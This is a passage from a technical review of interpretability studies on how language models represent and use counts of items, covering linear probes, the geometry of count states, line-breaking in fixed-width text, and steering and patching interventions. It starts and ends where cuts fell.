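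Shan and colleagues conjecture instead that broad retrieval accumulates noise as the number of records grows. Their measurements show that neighbouring totals become harder to separate, but not that the noise increases.

### Targeted retrieval

Shan and colleagues found that, when reasoning is on, some attention heads concentrate on each record in the passage just before the model adds it to its written list. They call this targeted retrieval and measure it by the share of a head's attention that falls on the next record to be listed.

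Of the attention that one Qwen head gave to the ten records in a passage, 92%, 89% and 90% went to the correct record just before the model wrote the third, fourth and fifth items. An even split would have been 10% per record. The researchers chose this passage partly because the model had listed all its records, so it shows the pattern but not how strong it typically is.

Listing also gathers the relevant facts into a short text near the answer, which may help even apart from counting. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs make models reason worse even when they can retrieve the relevant evidence and the added text is only whitespace. Its remedy is to have the model recite the evidence, and then to put that recitation just before the question in a new, shorter prompt.

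### The running index in a written list

Shan and colleagues compared Qwen with and without reasoning on 30 passages of ten records each. With reasoning, nearest-centroid classification identified the running index with 98% accuracy at the end of each listed item. Without reasoning, its accuracy was only 46% at the records in the passages.

Shan and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and a better internal count may not explain the whole gap. After inspecting the data, they chose passages for which Qwen had written a correct, complete and consecutively numbered list. They also compared listed items at layer 31 with records in the passage at layer 13. Most importantly, each listed item began with its number, so a classifier could read 7 from the state at the seventh item because the model had just written "7.", even if the model had no other count. The items were also similar in length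 and close together, which makes position in the list another strong cue.

The advantage is smaller when the sample includes lists in any format, whether or not the final answer was correct. The table gives nearest-centroid accuracy on held-out states for this and other conditions. In the bullet-list condition, the researchers turned off reasoning mode and told the models to list the records without numbering them.

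| Quantity and condition | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Running index, records in the passage, no reasoning | 46% | 40% |
| Running index, items listed during reasoning, any format | 59% | 72% |
| Running index, ten items listed without numbers during reasoning | 70% | 48% |
| Running index, unnumbered bullet list | 69% | 57% |
| Total, no reasoning | 67% | 58% |
| Total, after reasoning | 99% | 70% |
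| Total, after unnumbered bullet list | 100% | 88% |

The index remains decodable when the model writes no numbers, so copying a numeral can't be the whole explanation. Position in the text could still contribute, since each new item makes the text longer. The bullet-list results show that the clearer signal doesn't depend on a dedicated reasoning mode.

After reasoning, a classifier decodes the total about as accurately as the model reports it. On 100 passages not filtered by correctness, Qwen gave the right total 97% of the time and Gemma 70%, close to the classifier's 99% and 70%. Ait Hou and colleagues found a large gap between probe and answer for lists of words, but these results don't show one. One explanation for the match is that the answer state holds the length of the list the model wrote. If Gemma left a record out, both its answer and the classifier's would then miss the true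 total.

### From cities to flowers

A classifier that works only for cities might have learned something about city records instead of a general count. To check for this, Shan and colleagues fitted a classifier to predict the total from the answer state in passages about cities, then applied it unchanged to passages in which flowers or animals replaced the cities in both the records and the instructions.

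| Model and mode | Cities | Flowers | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 67% | 50% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, no reasoning | 58% | 43% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, reasoning | 70% | 70% | 77% |

When the topic changed from cities to flowers, accuracy without reasoning fell by 17 and 15 percentage points, while accuracy with reasoning fell by 2 points in Qwen and not at all in Gemma. Each figure comes from 100 passages, so smaller differences, such as Gemma's 5-point loss on animals, could easily be due to chance.

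Even the lowest score, 43%, is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so much of what the classifier uses carries over to other kinds of record. Accuracy could have dropped because the models represent totals somewhat differently for each topic, or because they count flowers less precisely. Fitting a new classifier to the flower passages would distinguish these explanations, because it should recover the lost accuracy only if the representation had changed.

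Shan and colleagues interpret the smaller loss with reasoning as a sign that reasoning removes noise from the representation, but written numbers could produce the same result. The last number in a numbered list of eight items is 8 whether the items are cities or flowers, so a classifier that relied on the numeral would transfer well. Repeating the test with unnumbered lists would show whether the count itself transfers.

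### Small transformers trained from scratch

Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to see whether broad and targeted retrieval can arise from ordinary training. Each model had four layers, with eight heads per layer. Each input named three characters, such as T, b and n, followed by 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare. The model had to report how many times the three characters occurred in total, with answers from 1 to 10.

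Two models trained on the same number of examples. One learned to give the total directly, and the other learned to list every occurrence in order, without numbers, before giving the total. On 100 test inputs, the model that listed the characters was right 95% of the time, and the direct model was right 21% of the time. Broad retrieval heads appeared in the first layer of the direct model, while targeted retrieval heads appeared in the last layer of the model that listed the characters.

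The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs. The model that listed the characters also received feedback on each character it wrote, which gave it more to learn from in every example. One of Behrens and colleagues' one-layer transformers reached 99.9% on lists of ten tokens, so the score of 21% isn't a general limit on counting without written steps.

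In the model that listed the characters, nearest-centroid classification recovered the total from the answer state 99% of the time when the list was correct, compared with 24% in the other model. But the same method identified the running index at the listed characters only 15 to 34% of the time, depending on the layer, so an accurate total doesn't seem to require a clearly separated running index. The model may instead determine the list's length after writing it.

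The training history supports this. The running index was 74% decodable after 200 training steps, before targeted retrieval had developed, but only 31% decodable after 10,000 steps, when the model counted well. Shan and colleagues suggest that the early score may reflect the regular structure of the list. The model could represent the length of a list long before it could reliably write one. After 400 steps, the total was perfectly decodable when the researchers supplied a correct list, although the model's own lists were exactly right only 2% of the time.

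### Longer passages and other studies

Shan and colleagues' decoding results for pretrained models cover two fairly small models, passages of about 10,000 tokens and at most ten records. They tested models' answers on passages of up to 100,000 tokens and twenty records, but the models given the longest passages were Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, whose hidden states they did not probe. It is therefore unknown whether a count can still be decoded at 100,000 tokens. No other published study appears to have decoded the number of scattered items from hidden states in passages of 10,000 tokens or more.

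*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) covers part of the problem by probing small networks that had to learn a new artificial language from examples in their input. The probes predicted how often a given character had followed the same preceding characters earlier in the input, as a raw count or a relative frequency. These occurrences could be far apart. Transformers encoded the relative frequencies better than other architectures did but had no clear advantage for raw counts, which fits with attention taking a weighted average over the input.

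The closest parallel outside text is the video benchmark *RepProbe*. Its real clips get longer as the number of repetitions rises. To remove this cue, the benchmark also includes 10,000 synthetic clips that all last four seconds and contain 1 to 20 repetitions, such as flashes of a disc. For both real and synthetic clips, linear probes on the final-layer state gave considerably more accurate counts than the models' own answers.

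However, the models normally receive only 16 frames from each clip, so a clip with 20 flashes has more repetitions than frames. At the highest counts, the probe therefore can't be reading a tally of repetitions that the model saw one by one. It may instead be using another pattern in the frames that varies with the number of repetitions.

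## How counts are arranged in activation space

A linear probe can read a count accurately from hidden states that don't lie along a straight line. If a model placed the states for counts 1 to 150 at equal steps around a half circle, a linear probe on the circle's two coordinates would reach an R² of 0.985. Its estimate would still be 14 too high at count 1 and 14 too low at count 150. A nearest-centroid classifier would identify every count, because each would have a distinct state.

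### A count that the model uses

The clearest example of a curved count comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025) examined how it breaks lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line already holds 42. A short word such as "tin" would still fit, but the next word, "aluminum", does not, so the model has to start a new line. Tokens aren't labeled with their length, so the model has to learn how many characters each one has and keep track of the total since the last line break.

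The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the model's hidden states. A linear probe recovered the character count early in the network with an R² of 0.985, the same value as in the half-circle example. They then averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages. The averages formed a twisting curve that resembles a helix in the first three dimensions.

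The team also described the states with a learned dictionary of features, which are directions in activation space. Only a few features are active at any one token. Ten features covered the character count, each active over its own range. On the word before "aluminum", for example, a feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65 were both active. Combinations of two or three neighbouring features closely reproduced the curve.

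Gurnee and colleagues argue that a straight line would represent counts poorly. If 150 states were evenly spaced on a line, either the vectors for large counts would be very long or the gaps between neighbours would be tiny. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbours apart while keeping all the vectors similar in length.

The second reason concerns comparison. The model has to compare the current count i with the line width w, and an attention head does this by multiplying two vectors. If each were a single number, the product would simply grow with i and w and would not peak near the end of the line. In two dimensions, a head can turn one vector relative to the other. If it places the count at angle θi and the width at angle θ(w − ε), their product is

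cos(θi) cos(θ(w − ε)) + sin(θi) sin(θ(w − ε)) = cos(θ(w − ε − i)).

The alignment between the count and width directions is largest when the count is ε characters short of the width, whatever the width is. The researchers found attention heads that do something similar in more dimensions. Before a head's transformation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine was close to 1 for pairs in which the count was slightly below the width.

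One such head produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets distinguish counts across the whole range. Near the end of the network, the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Interventions showed that the model uses this count. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the replacement was limited to those six dimensions.

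The count also depends on a reference token, as the theoretical constructions do on a start token. Several early heads attend to the last line break and combine the number of tokens since it with a correction for long and short words. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes, drew some of this attention away and disrupted the model's prediction of the next line break, although the length of the line stayed the same.

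Line breaking is probably easier than answering "how many?" because models see a great deal of wrapped text in training and never have to write the character count as a number. The count is also approximate. Classifiers for the individual counts had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters early in the network.

### The same task in open-weight models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study on open-weight models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table shows how often the models predicted a line break where one belonged, and how well a linear probe at its best layer recovered the character count. The last column gives the share of variance among the average states explained by three dimensions.

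| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best R² | Best layer | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 | 95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across the family | 0.49 | 18 | 98% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across the family | 0.36 | 6 | 79% |

Most of these models also had smooth curves of average states, and the features again responded to limited ranges of counts. But the best layer was never one of the first two, and the probes were much less accurate than in Claude. If counts are evenly spread, Gemma-2-9B's R² of 0.87 means an error of about 16 characters, longer than most words.

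A probe's R² is a poor guide to how well a model predicts line breaks. Pythia-160m had a higher R² than Pythia-410m but predicted far fewer line breaks, and the Gemma-3 family did well even though the probe for its 4B model reached an R² of only 0.49. Either a straight-line fit misses much of what these models represent, or they rely on other information. Size doesn't explain the differences either, since the largest GPT-2 model predicted only 20% of line breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%. T-Tech suspects that the differences come from the training data.

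Every line in T-Tech's study had the same width, so the number of characters remaining was always that width minus the number used, and a probe for one would work equally well for the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by varying the width. T-Tech also didn't intervene in the models, so its results show that the curves exist but not that the models use them.

### Orderly averages, overlapping states

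Average hidden states for successive item counts also form orderly curves. Shan and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of each audit record and averaged these states separately for each running index, from first to tenth. Three dimensions explained 98.1% of the variance among the ten averages in Qwen3-8B and 97.5% in Gemma-4-E4B. The curve looks clean because averaging removes the variation between passages. Individual states, however, overlap so much that nearest-centroid classification assigned fewer than half of them to the correct index.

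One dimension can explain most of the variance among average activations without arranging counts on an evenly graded scale. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) studied bracket depth, the number of brackets opened but not yet closed. In three open-weight models, one dimension explained over 90% of the variance among the average activations for depths 0 to 10. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, while depth 0 stood apart, so the dimension may mostly separate zero from everything else. Probes identified the exact depth for only 53 to 57% of held-out tokens.

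### Large counts lie closer together

Whether a model can tell two neighbouring counts apart depends on both the distance between them and the spread of the states around each. Shan and colleagues combined the two in a measure they call relative noise. For counts n and n + 1, they drew a line through the two average states and measured new states along it:

η_n = s_n / D_n,

where s_n is the standard deviation within each count, pooled over the two, and D_n is the distance between the two averages. If the states are normally distributed, a boundary halfway between the averages puts a state on the wrong side with probability Φ(−1/(2η_n)). With a relative noise of 0.2, this happens 0.6% of the time. With eight times as much, it happens 38% of the time.

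In the answer state, measured in 10,000-token passages without reasoning, relative noise was higher for the steps between 8, 9 and 10 records than for those between 1, 2 and 3. It was 7.9 times higher in Qwen (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 13.6) and 8.6 times higher in Gemma (4.4 to 14.7).

Most of the rise came from shrinking distances between neighbouring counts. These distances fell by about 94% in Qwen and 89% in Gemma, while the spread within a count fell by about a third in Qwen and grew by a quarter in Gemma. The table compares the shrinkage in distance with that expected from three simple codes.

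| Arrangement | Step size at 8–10 relative to 1–3 |
|---|---|
| Even steps along a line | 1 |
| Logarithm of the count | 0.20 |
| Idealised start-token weight, 1/(k + 1) | 0.08 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, measured | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B, measured | 0.06 |

The measured values lie on either side of the value for the start-token code. However, results from two models can't show that the models use this code, and many later layers have also transformed these states. Shan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The spread they measured is variation between passages, and the models may not read the count along the lines the researchers drew.

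In *Count Me If You Can*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, Bai and Mehrotra report similar crowding in two models of about 30 billion parameters. The average states for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for small ones. Small counts formed clean, well-separated paths, while large counts spread over more dimensions and became unstable near the output. A linear probe could recover the count even when the model answered wrongly.

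Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, looked for the same crowding of larger counts in Qwen3-4B, using prompts of fixed length. Each prompt contained 256 letters of two kinds, and the model had to count one kind. At the last layer, the steps between counts from 91 to 100 were 0.45 times as long as those between counts from 1 to 10, so crowding occurs even when the input doesn't get longer. The simplest theory of attention doesn't explain this, because the averages that a head computes are evenly spaced when the total length is fixed and all items get equal scores.

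The average activations for counts of 1 to 10 lay almost on a line, with an effective number of dimensions of 1.3, while those for 91 to 100 had 6.8. Some of this difference may be sampling noise, because Shaffy and colleagues averaged only twelve prompts per count. Random errors point in many directions, which raises the effective number of dimensions, and they matter more when the true steps between counts are small. They also lengthen the measured steps, so the real crowding could be stronger than the measured 0.45.

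Crowding also affects how one should fit a linear probe. The probe needs large weights to turn a small step between states into a difference of one, but the ridge penalty discourages large weights. In Qwen3-4B, weakening the penalty let the weight vector grow from a length of about 1,200 to 2,340 and raised rounded accuracy from 50% to 67%. Removing the penalty reduced rounded accuracy to 63%, probably because the probe then fitted noise. Too strong a penalty can therefore make large counts look less precise than they are.

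### Written numbers have a different code

Models seem to represent each digit of a numeral in the text separately. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, fitted a probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000. Each probe represents a digit t as the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)), so the ten digits are evenly spaced around a circle. On held-out numbers, the probes recovered every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that placed all the numbers around a single circle recovered the right value less than 1% of the time.

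Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so tokenization alone doesn't explain the digits. Levy and Geva also tested whether Llama uses them. They gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should change a 7 into a 2 and the answer into 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A comparable shift along a straight line did so less than 1% of the time, so the circular digits have some effect on the answer but probably aren't the only way the model encodes numbers.

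A model could have both a rough linear code for magnitude and a more exact code for digits, which would resolve the apparent conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that models encode the value of numbers linearly. Zhu and colleagues fitted their probes to the logarithm of numbers with two to ten digits. A probe that used only the number of digits would already reach an R² of about 0.99 if the numbers were evenly distributed within each length. Their probes' estimates were within 1% of the true value less than half the time.

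Bassi and Tomar found no orderly curve for the order of magnitude of numbers in ordinary web text, although linear probes partly recovered it. Findings about written numerals may therefore not apply to counts. The errors of exactly 10 or 100 that Dai and Fan observed do resemble Llama's addition errors, which were mostly multiples of 10 or 100. However, such errors could arise when the model converts a count into a numeral, even if it doesn't represent the count itself in digits.

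### The comparison with human number sense

People who estimate a quantity without counting make errors that grow roughly in proportion to the number, a pattern known as scalar variability. Gurnee and colleagues note that Claude's features similarly cover wider ranges at larger character counts. They also compare the features to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is in a particular location.

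Shan and colleagues tested scalar variability against the models' answers. They assumed that the noise in a count of N records is N times the noise in a count of one, and that the model rounds the result. The formula captured the general decline in accuracy, but the actual decline was more abrupt. In short passages without reasoning, a noise level that matches the median accuracy of 30% with ten records would give 80% with three and 15% with twenty, but the actual figures were 100% and 0%.

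The hidden states don't closely follow the human pattern either. If noise were proportional to the count, relative noise would be about 4.3 times higher at 8 to 10 records than at 1 to 3. That ratio is just below the confidence intervals for both of Shan and colleagues' models. In Qwen3-4B the difference goes the other way. On a logarithmic scale, which is often used to describe human number sense, the steps at 91 to 100 would be 4% as long as those at 1 to 10, but Shaffy and colleagues measured 45%.

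If a model compares written numerals by their approximate size, it should make fewer errors when the numbers are farther apart. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers was larger when they differed in only one digit, and its error rate did not fall steadily as the gap grew. It was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed.

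## Whether changing the internal count changes the answer

A good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the count, so researchers also change the decoded value inside the model and check whether the answer changes to match.

Steering can link the answer to one direction in the model's activations, but it can fail if the model stores the count in some other form. Patching the whole state is more likely to transfer the count, but it also transfers everything else in the state. In published experiments, narrow edits have mostly failed and broad ones have mostly succeeded.

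### One direction at the answer state

Steering the answer state almost never changed the answers of the six models that Dai and Fan tested. They steered at four depths, both by setting the fitted count coordinate to a chosen value and by adding multiples of the average step between successive counts. The edits were large enough to matter, since in one model a shift of twenty counts moved the last-layer state by 57% of the distance between genuine count states. Only gpt-oss-120b responded, in its last two probed layers, where extreme targets sometimes pushed the answer to one fixed number instead of the intended one.

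Patching the whole state at the last layer transferred the answer in 20 of 20 trials per model, and patching everything except the count coordinate was just as reliable. Patching only that coordinate never transferred the answer at any depth. But the coordinate accounts for only 3 to 9% of the squared difference between two states, so patching everything else is almost the same as patching the whole state. The comparison rules out the count coordinate as the carrier of the answer but doesn't identify what carries it.

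Dai and Fan also tested a circular code for the last digit. They rotated the last-layer state in the plane that best encoded a pattern repeating every ten counts, which should have changed the last digit by a known amount. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never by that amount.

Editing several directions at once does affect the answer. Dai and Fan patched the main directions along which the average answer state varies with the count, and 8 to 32 of these, depending on the model, were enough to produce 90% of the effect of patching the whole state. In long passages, Shan and colleagues removed only the three main directions from the answer state. In late layers, this caused larger counting errors than removing perpendicular components of the same size. The answer therefore depends on a small subspace in which the state varies with the count, but not on the single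 direction that a ridge probe finds.

### Shifting every item in the list

The model might use the count before it reaches the answer state, so Dai and Fan also edited the item states. They recorded how these states change along a list. Then, at every item from a chosen point onwards, they replaced the count component at running index i with the one recorded at i + δ, for δ between −8 and 8. If the model took its count entirely from the edited component, its answer would change by one for each unit of δ.

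The table shows the change at the layers that responded most. The random shift has the same size but points in an unrelated direction. The last column covers lists up to 1.25 times the model's counting capacity.

| Model | Layer | Change in answer per unit of δ (95% interval) | Random shift | Past capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 14 of 30 | 0.52 (0.33 to 0.74) | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 (0.32 to 0.53) | −0.07 | 0.08 |
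| gpt-oss-20b | 17 of 24 | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.45) | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.28) | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 12 of 52 | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.14) | −0.01 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19 of 80 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.10) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 19 of 40 | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.06) | 0.02 | −0.01 |

In three models the answer moved in the intended direction, but on average by about half the intended amount or less. At layer 17 of gpt-oss-20b, a random shift also raised the answer, so the effect there is less specific to the count.

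The edit had no effect at the earliest probed layer of any model, where later layers could still recompute the count from the tokens. It also had no effect late in the network, after the answer had formed. These models therefore seem to read the count from the items at intermediate layers. The other three models may do the same at layers that Dai and Fan did not probe, or they may use information that the edit left unchanged.

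This edit is much broader than steering. The count component has 8 to 32 dimensions and accounts for 64 to 99.9% of the variance among the item states. Because every item in these lists is identical, the edit also shifts whatever the states encode about position.

Past the capacity limit, shifting the count component had almost no effect on the answer. In Gemma, random shifts of the same size now had a large effect. The item states still influenced the answer, but no longer in a way that tracked the count.

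Shan and colleagues intervened along a single direction at an item rather than at the answer state. For each model, they used ten three-record passages on which it had originally answered correctly. They shifted the model's state at every token of the last record by one standard deviation along a direction fitted to the running index. For indices from 1 to 10, this shift corresponds to about three records if the direction tracks the index well.

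Gemma-4-E4B's answers never changed. Shifting the index upwards in Qwen3-8B changed seven answers across two layers, but six fell from 3 to 2 and only one rose to 4. Random directions also lowered some answers, so the fitted direction did not reliably control the count.

### A count that responded to steering

Shan and colleagues tried this because an earlier study had reported success. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of one to nine fruit names separated by commas. They averaged the hidden states at each list position over different fruits, then subtracted one position's average from another's. Adding the sixth position's average minus the third's to the third item's hidden state should make that item act like the sixth.

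The intended number became more probable and often became the top answer. Differences computed from lists of fruit also worked on lists of animals, with accuracy ranging from 54% for a shift of one position to 81% for a shift of four.

The three studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Hasani and colleagues | Dai and Fan | Shan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Lists of up to nine words | Lists of several dozen identical items | Three records in a 10,000-token passage |
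| Edited state | One list item | Answer state | Last record |
| Direction | Difference between two positions' averages | Probe direction or average step per count | Probe direction |
| Layers edited | 21 to 26 | One at a time | One at a time |
| Result | Number moved as intended | Almost no change | No reliable control |

The position of the edit probably matters. Dai and Fan found that broad edits to the items changed the answer at layers where edits to the answer state did not. But this can't explain why Shan and colleagues failed, since they also edited an item.

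The choice of direction may explain that failure. A probe's weight vector is the direction that best predicts the count, which may differ from the direction in which states move when the count rises. Suppose a state has two coordinates, n + e and e, where n is the count and e is a disturbance that varies between prompts. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers n exactly. Steering along the probe's weight vector to raise its estimate by three adds 1.5 to the first coordinate and subtracts 1.5 from the second. A real increase of three items would add 3 to the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged. If the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate, steering with the probe produces half the intended change, while steering with the difference between the average states at the two counts produces all of it.

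Dai and Fan also added the average step between counts, so the probe direction can't be the only reason their edits failed. Hasani and colleagues used the step between two particular counts, which can point in a different direction from the average step over the whole range if the states lie on a curve. Editing six layers together also gives the model less opportunity to restore the original value.

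The outcome measure may also matter. Hasani and colleagues describe the result both as a shift in the model's predicted number and as a shift in the edited item's decoded count. If they decoded the item in isolation, the rest of the list could not offset the edit. But in the long passages, attention heads read many records at once, and the unedited ones still carried their original information. Testing both kinds of direction on the same items in one model would show how much the direction itself matters.

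### Reading a count by moving one item

Hasani and colleagues decode individual items with a method they call CountScope. They give the model a short prompt that contains a placeholder item and asks how many items there are, then replace the placeholder's hidden states with those of an item from another list. If the state of the seventh apple makes the model answer 7, that state carries the number in a form the model can use to answer.

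Unlike a probe, CountScope needs no labelled examples, because the model converts the state into a number. The researchers developed it after finding the logit lens too noisy for counts. But CountScope doesn't show that the model uses this state when it counts the original list.

When the question came before a list of one repeated fruit, Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct running index an average probability of at least 0.84 for each of the nine items. In lists of different fruits, the probability fell to 0.57 for the fifth item and 0.12 for the ninth. In these mixed lists, the commas were more informative than the fruits, and from the second comma on, a comma's state gave the index of the next item with a probability of at least 0.90.

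To test whether the answer depends on the commas, the researchers replaced the state of every comma with that of the first. For repeated fruits, the probability of the correct answer fell by 0.26 in lists of three and by at least 0.97 in lists of six or more. But Qwen2.5-7B still counted repeated fruits correctly at least 97% of the time when the lists had no separators. Llama 3, a model of similar size, was correct only 19 to 25% of the time on such lists.

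If models count both separators and items, this could help explain why changing the delimiter can alter counting capacity so much. However, replacing the comma states also creates a combination that never occurs in normal text, which may disrupt the model in other ways.

#### Continuing from another list

In a second experiment, Hasani and colleagues copied the states of the last k items of one list onto the first k items of another. Suppose the first list has five items, the second has seven, and k is 2. A model that continued from the copied count would answer 5 + 7 − 2 = 10. The table shows the average probability of the answer predicted this way when the researchers copied the states of the items and any commas between them.

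| Items copied | Qwen2.5, question first | Llama 3, question first | Qwen2.5, question last | Llama 3, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

When the question came first, copying two or three items usually made the model continue from the other list. Hasani and colleagues conclude that the internal counter is memoryless, meaning it updates the most recent count without adding up all earlier items. But copying one item almost never produced the predicted answer, so the latest item alone isn't enough. Fruit and comma tokens both contribute. With two items, copying only the fruits gave a probability of 0.58 in Qwen and 0.17 in Llama, while copying only the comma gave 0.23 and 0.41.

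The effect was also weak when the question came after the list. Because the model processes the items before the question in this order, it may store less usable information at the items, or it may gather the count differently after processing the question.

The researchers summarise these results with a score that averages the rise in the predicted answer's probability and the fall in the original answer's. The score can be positive even when a patch only lowers the original answer's probability. Copying one item in Llama 3 scored 0.33, although the predicted answer's probability was only 0.03. The probabilities are therefore better evidence than the score of whether the count transferred.

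Another experiment replaced only the final items of a list. When the replacements came from a longer list, the answer tended to match that list's count. When they came from a shorter list, the answer usually fell only by the number of items replaced. Hasani and colleagues infer that the model looks for the largest count stored anywhere in the list. If so, lowering the count at the last item would have little effect, because the item before it still carries a count only one lower.

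They also argue that the number of layers limits counting, because CountScope could decode small counts from about layer 5 but could decode a count of nine only from about layer 16. But the required depth can't keep growing at that rate, because Dai and Fan found at least 28 reliable list lengths in every model they probed, including gpt-oss-20b, which has only 24 layers.

### Transplanting the end of a longer list

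Dai and Fan ran a similar test on longer lists. They replaced the hidden states of the last few items in a recipient list with those from the end of a donor list, then added new items. If the donor has 14 items, the recipient has 20 and five more follow, a model that continues from the transplanted states should output 19, while one that counts the items in the visible text should output 25.

They selected the number of items and layers using separate examples before testing new pairs of lists. All the edits below start at layer 5 or 8 and continue through later layers.

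| Model | Items transplanted | Exactly the donor's count plus the new items |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 10 of 13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12 | 9 of 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 to 12 | 7 of 18 |

In gpt-oss-20b, 12 of the 13 answers differed from the prediction by at most one. Gemma's answer matched the prediction exactly in all nine cases where the transplanted count was no higher than the count in its own states, and was off by one or more in the others. Writing the recipient's own states back changed nothing, so the editing procedure itself did not cause these results.

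Transplanting one, two or four items had no effect in gpt-oss-20b, so it seems to spread the information over more items than Qwen2.5-7B uses for a short fruit list. Transplants that began at layer 10 or later failed in all three models, which suggests the models have already passed the count to later items by then.

#### Position and content

A transplant could carry the donor items' positions in the prompt instead of their count. Dai and Fan tested this with donor lists that had the same count as the recipient list but different padding, which shifts every item's position. All eight answers from gpt-oss-20b stayed the same, so absolute position in the prompt can't explain the effect in that model. But the transplant could still carry an item's distance from the start of the list, which rises with the count.

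Position also affects whether a transplant works. Replacing the keys and values, the vectors that attention computes from each hidden state, transferred nothing. The keys include the donor's position, whereas when hidden states are transplanted, the model computes new keys for the recipient's position. Padding that brought the two lists' positions closer also made the predictions more accurate.

When the items differ, a whole-state patch can change how the model reads the text. Dai and Fan ran into this problem on a task in which objects swap places. They first transplanted the states of a donor's last sentence, which named a different swap. The model then placed all 144 affected objects in the donor's locations, but it also reported the donor's swap when asked what the last sentence said. The patch had replaced the sentence's content, so they discarded this design.

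In a second design, the donor passage differed only in an earlier swap, and the researchers transplanted the states of a final sentence that was identical in both passages. Gemma 4 26B then gave the donor's locations for 28 to 59% of the affected objects, compared with 13 to 39% when the researchers wrote its own states back. It still reported the earlier swap correctly. States at the end of a passage can therefore carry a summary of what came before, and such summaries aren't specific to counts.

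With reasoning switched on, the model gave the correct location in 38 of 39 edited cases by rereading the written history, even though the edit had changed what it carried forward.

### Interventions on scattered records

In long passages, every record contains a different city and score, so patching a whole hidden state changes the content as well as the count. Shan and colleagues replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length. They then restored the original hidden states at those positions, one layer at a time, and measured how much closer this moved the model's probability-weighted answer to the true count.

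Restoring the states at layer 1 reduced the error by about half of the true count in both models. A perfect repair would not reach 100%, because the measure considers only answers from 1 to 10. Correcting an answer of 1 would reduce the error by an average of 71% of the true count. However, layer-1 states still mostly reflect the words, so restoring them is close to putting the records back into the text.

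The effect fell below 5% after layer 23 in Qwen3-8B and layer 18 in Gemma-4-E4B, presumably because the model had by then copied the information it needed to later positions. Restoring only the last token of each record changed the result by at most 1.5 percentage points at any layer, even though probes decode the running index from that token. The count at that token therefore isn't enough to restore the answer when the rest of the record is missing.

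#### Removing retrieval heads

The next test used passages containing one to five records and removed the heads that attend broadly from the answer position to the records. Removing 32 such heads in Qwen changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. Removing six in Gemma changed it by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads.

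These percentages measure how far the answer moved, not how accuracy changed. Among answers that were initially correct, removing the selected heads made 67.5% wrong in Qwen and 33.3% wrong in Gemma, while removing random heads made 8.8% wrong in Qwen and 12.5% wrong in Gemma. The selected heads help the model count, but they might do so by finding the records rather than by carrying a count already stored in those records.

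#### Patching the answer state

Shan and colleagues then swapped whole answer states between prompts with different counts, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly. When they swapped states at the last layer, the answer matched the source prompt's count in 23 of 24 cases in Qwen and all 26 in Gemma. States from a prompt with the same count as the target never produced the other number.

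Success at the last layer is nearly guaranteed by the architecture, because the output head computes the next token from that state alone. It is more informative to ask how early such a patch begins to work. In the identical-item lists of Dai and Fan, it transferred at least 80% of first answer tokens only from these layers onwards:

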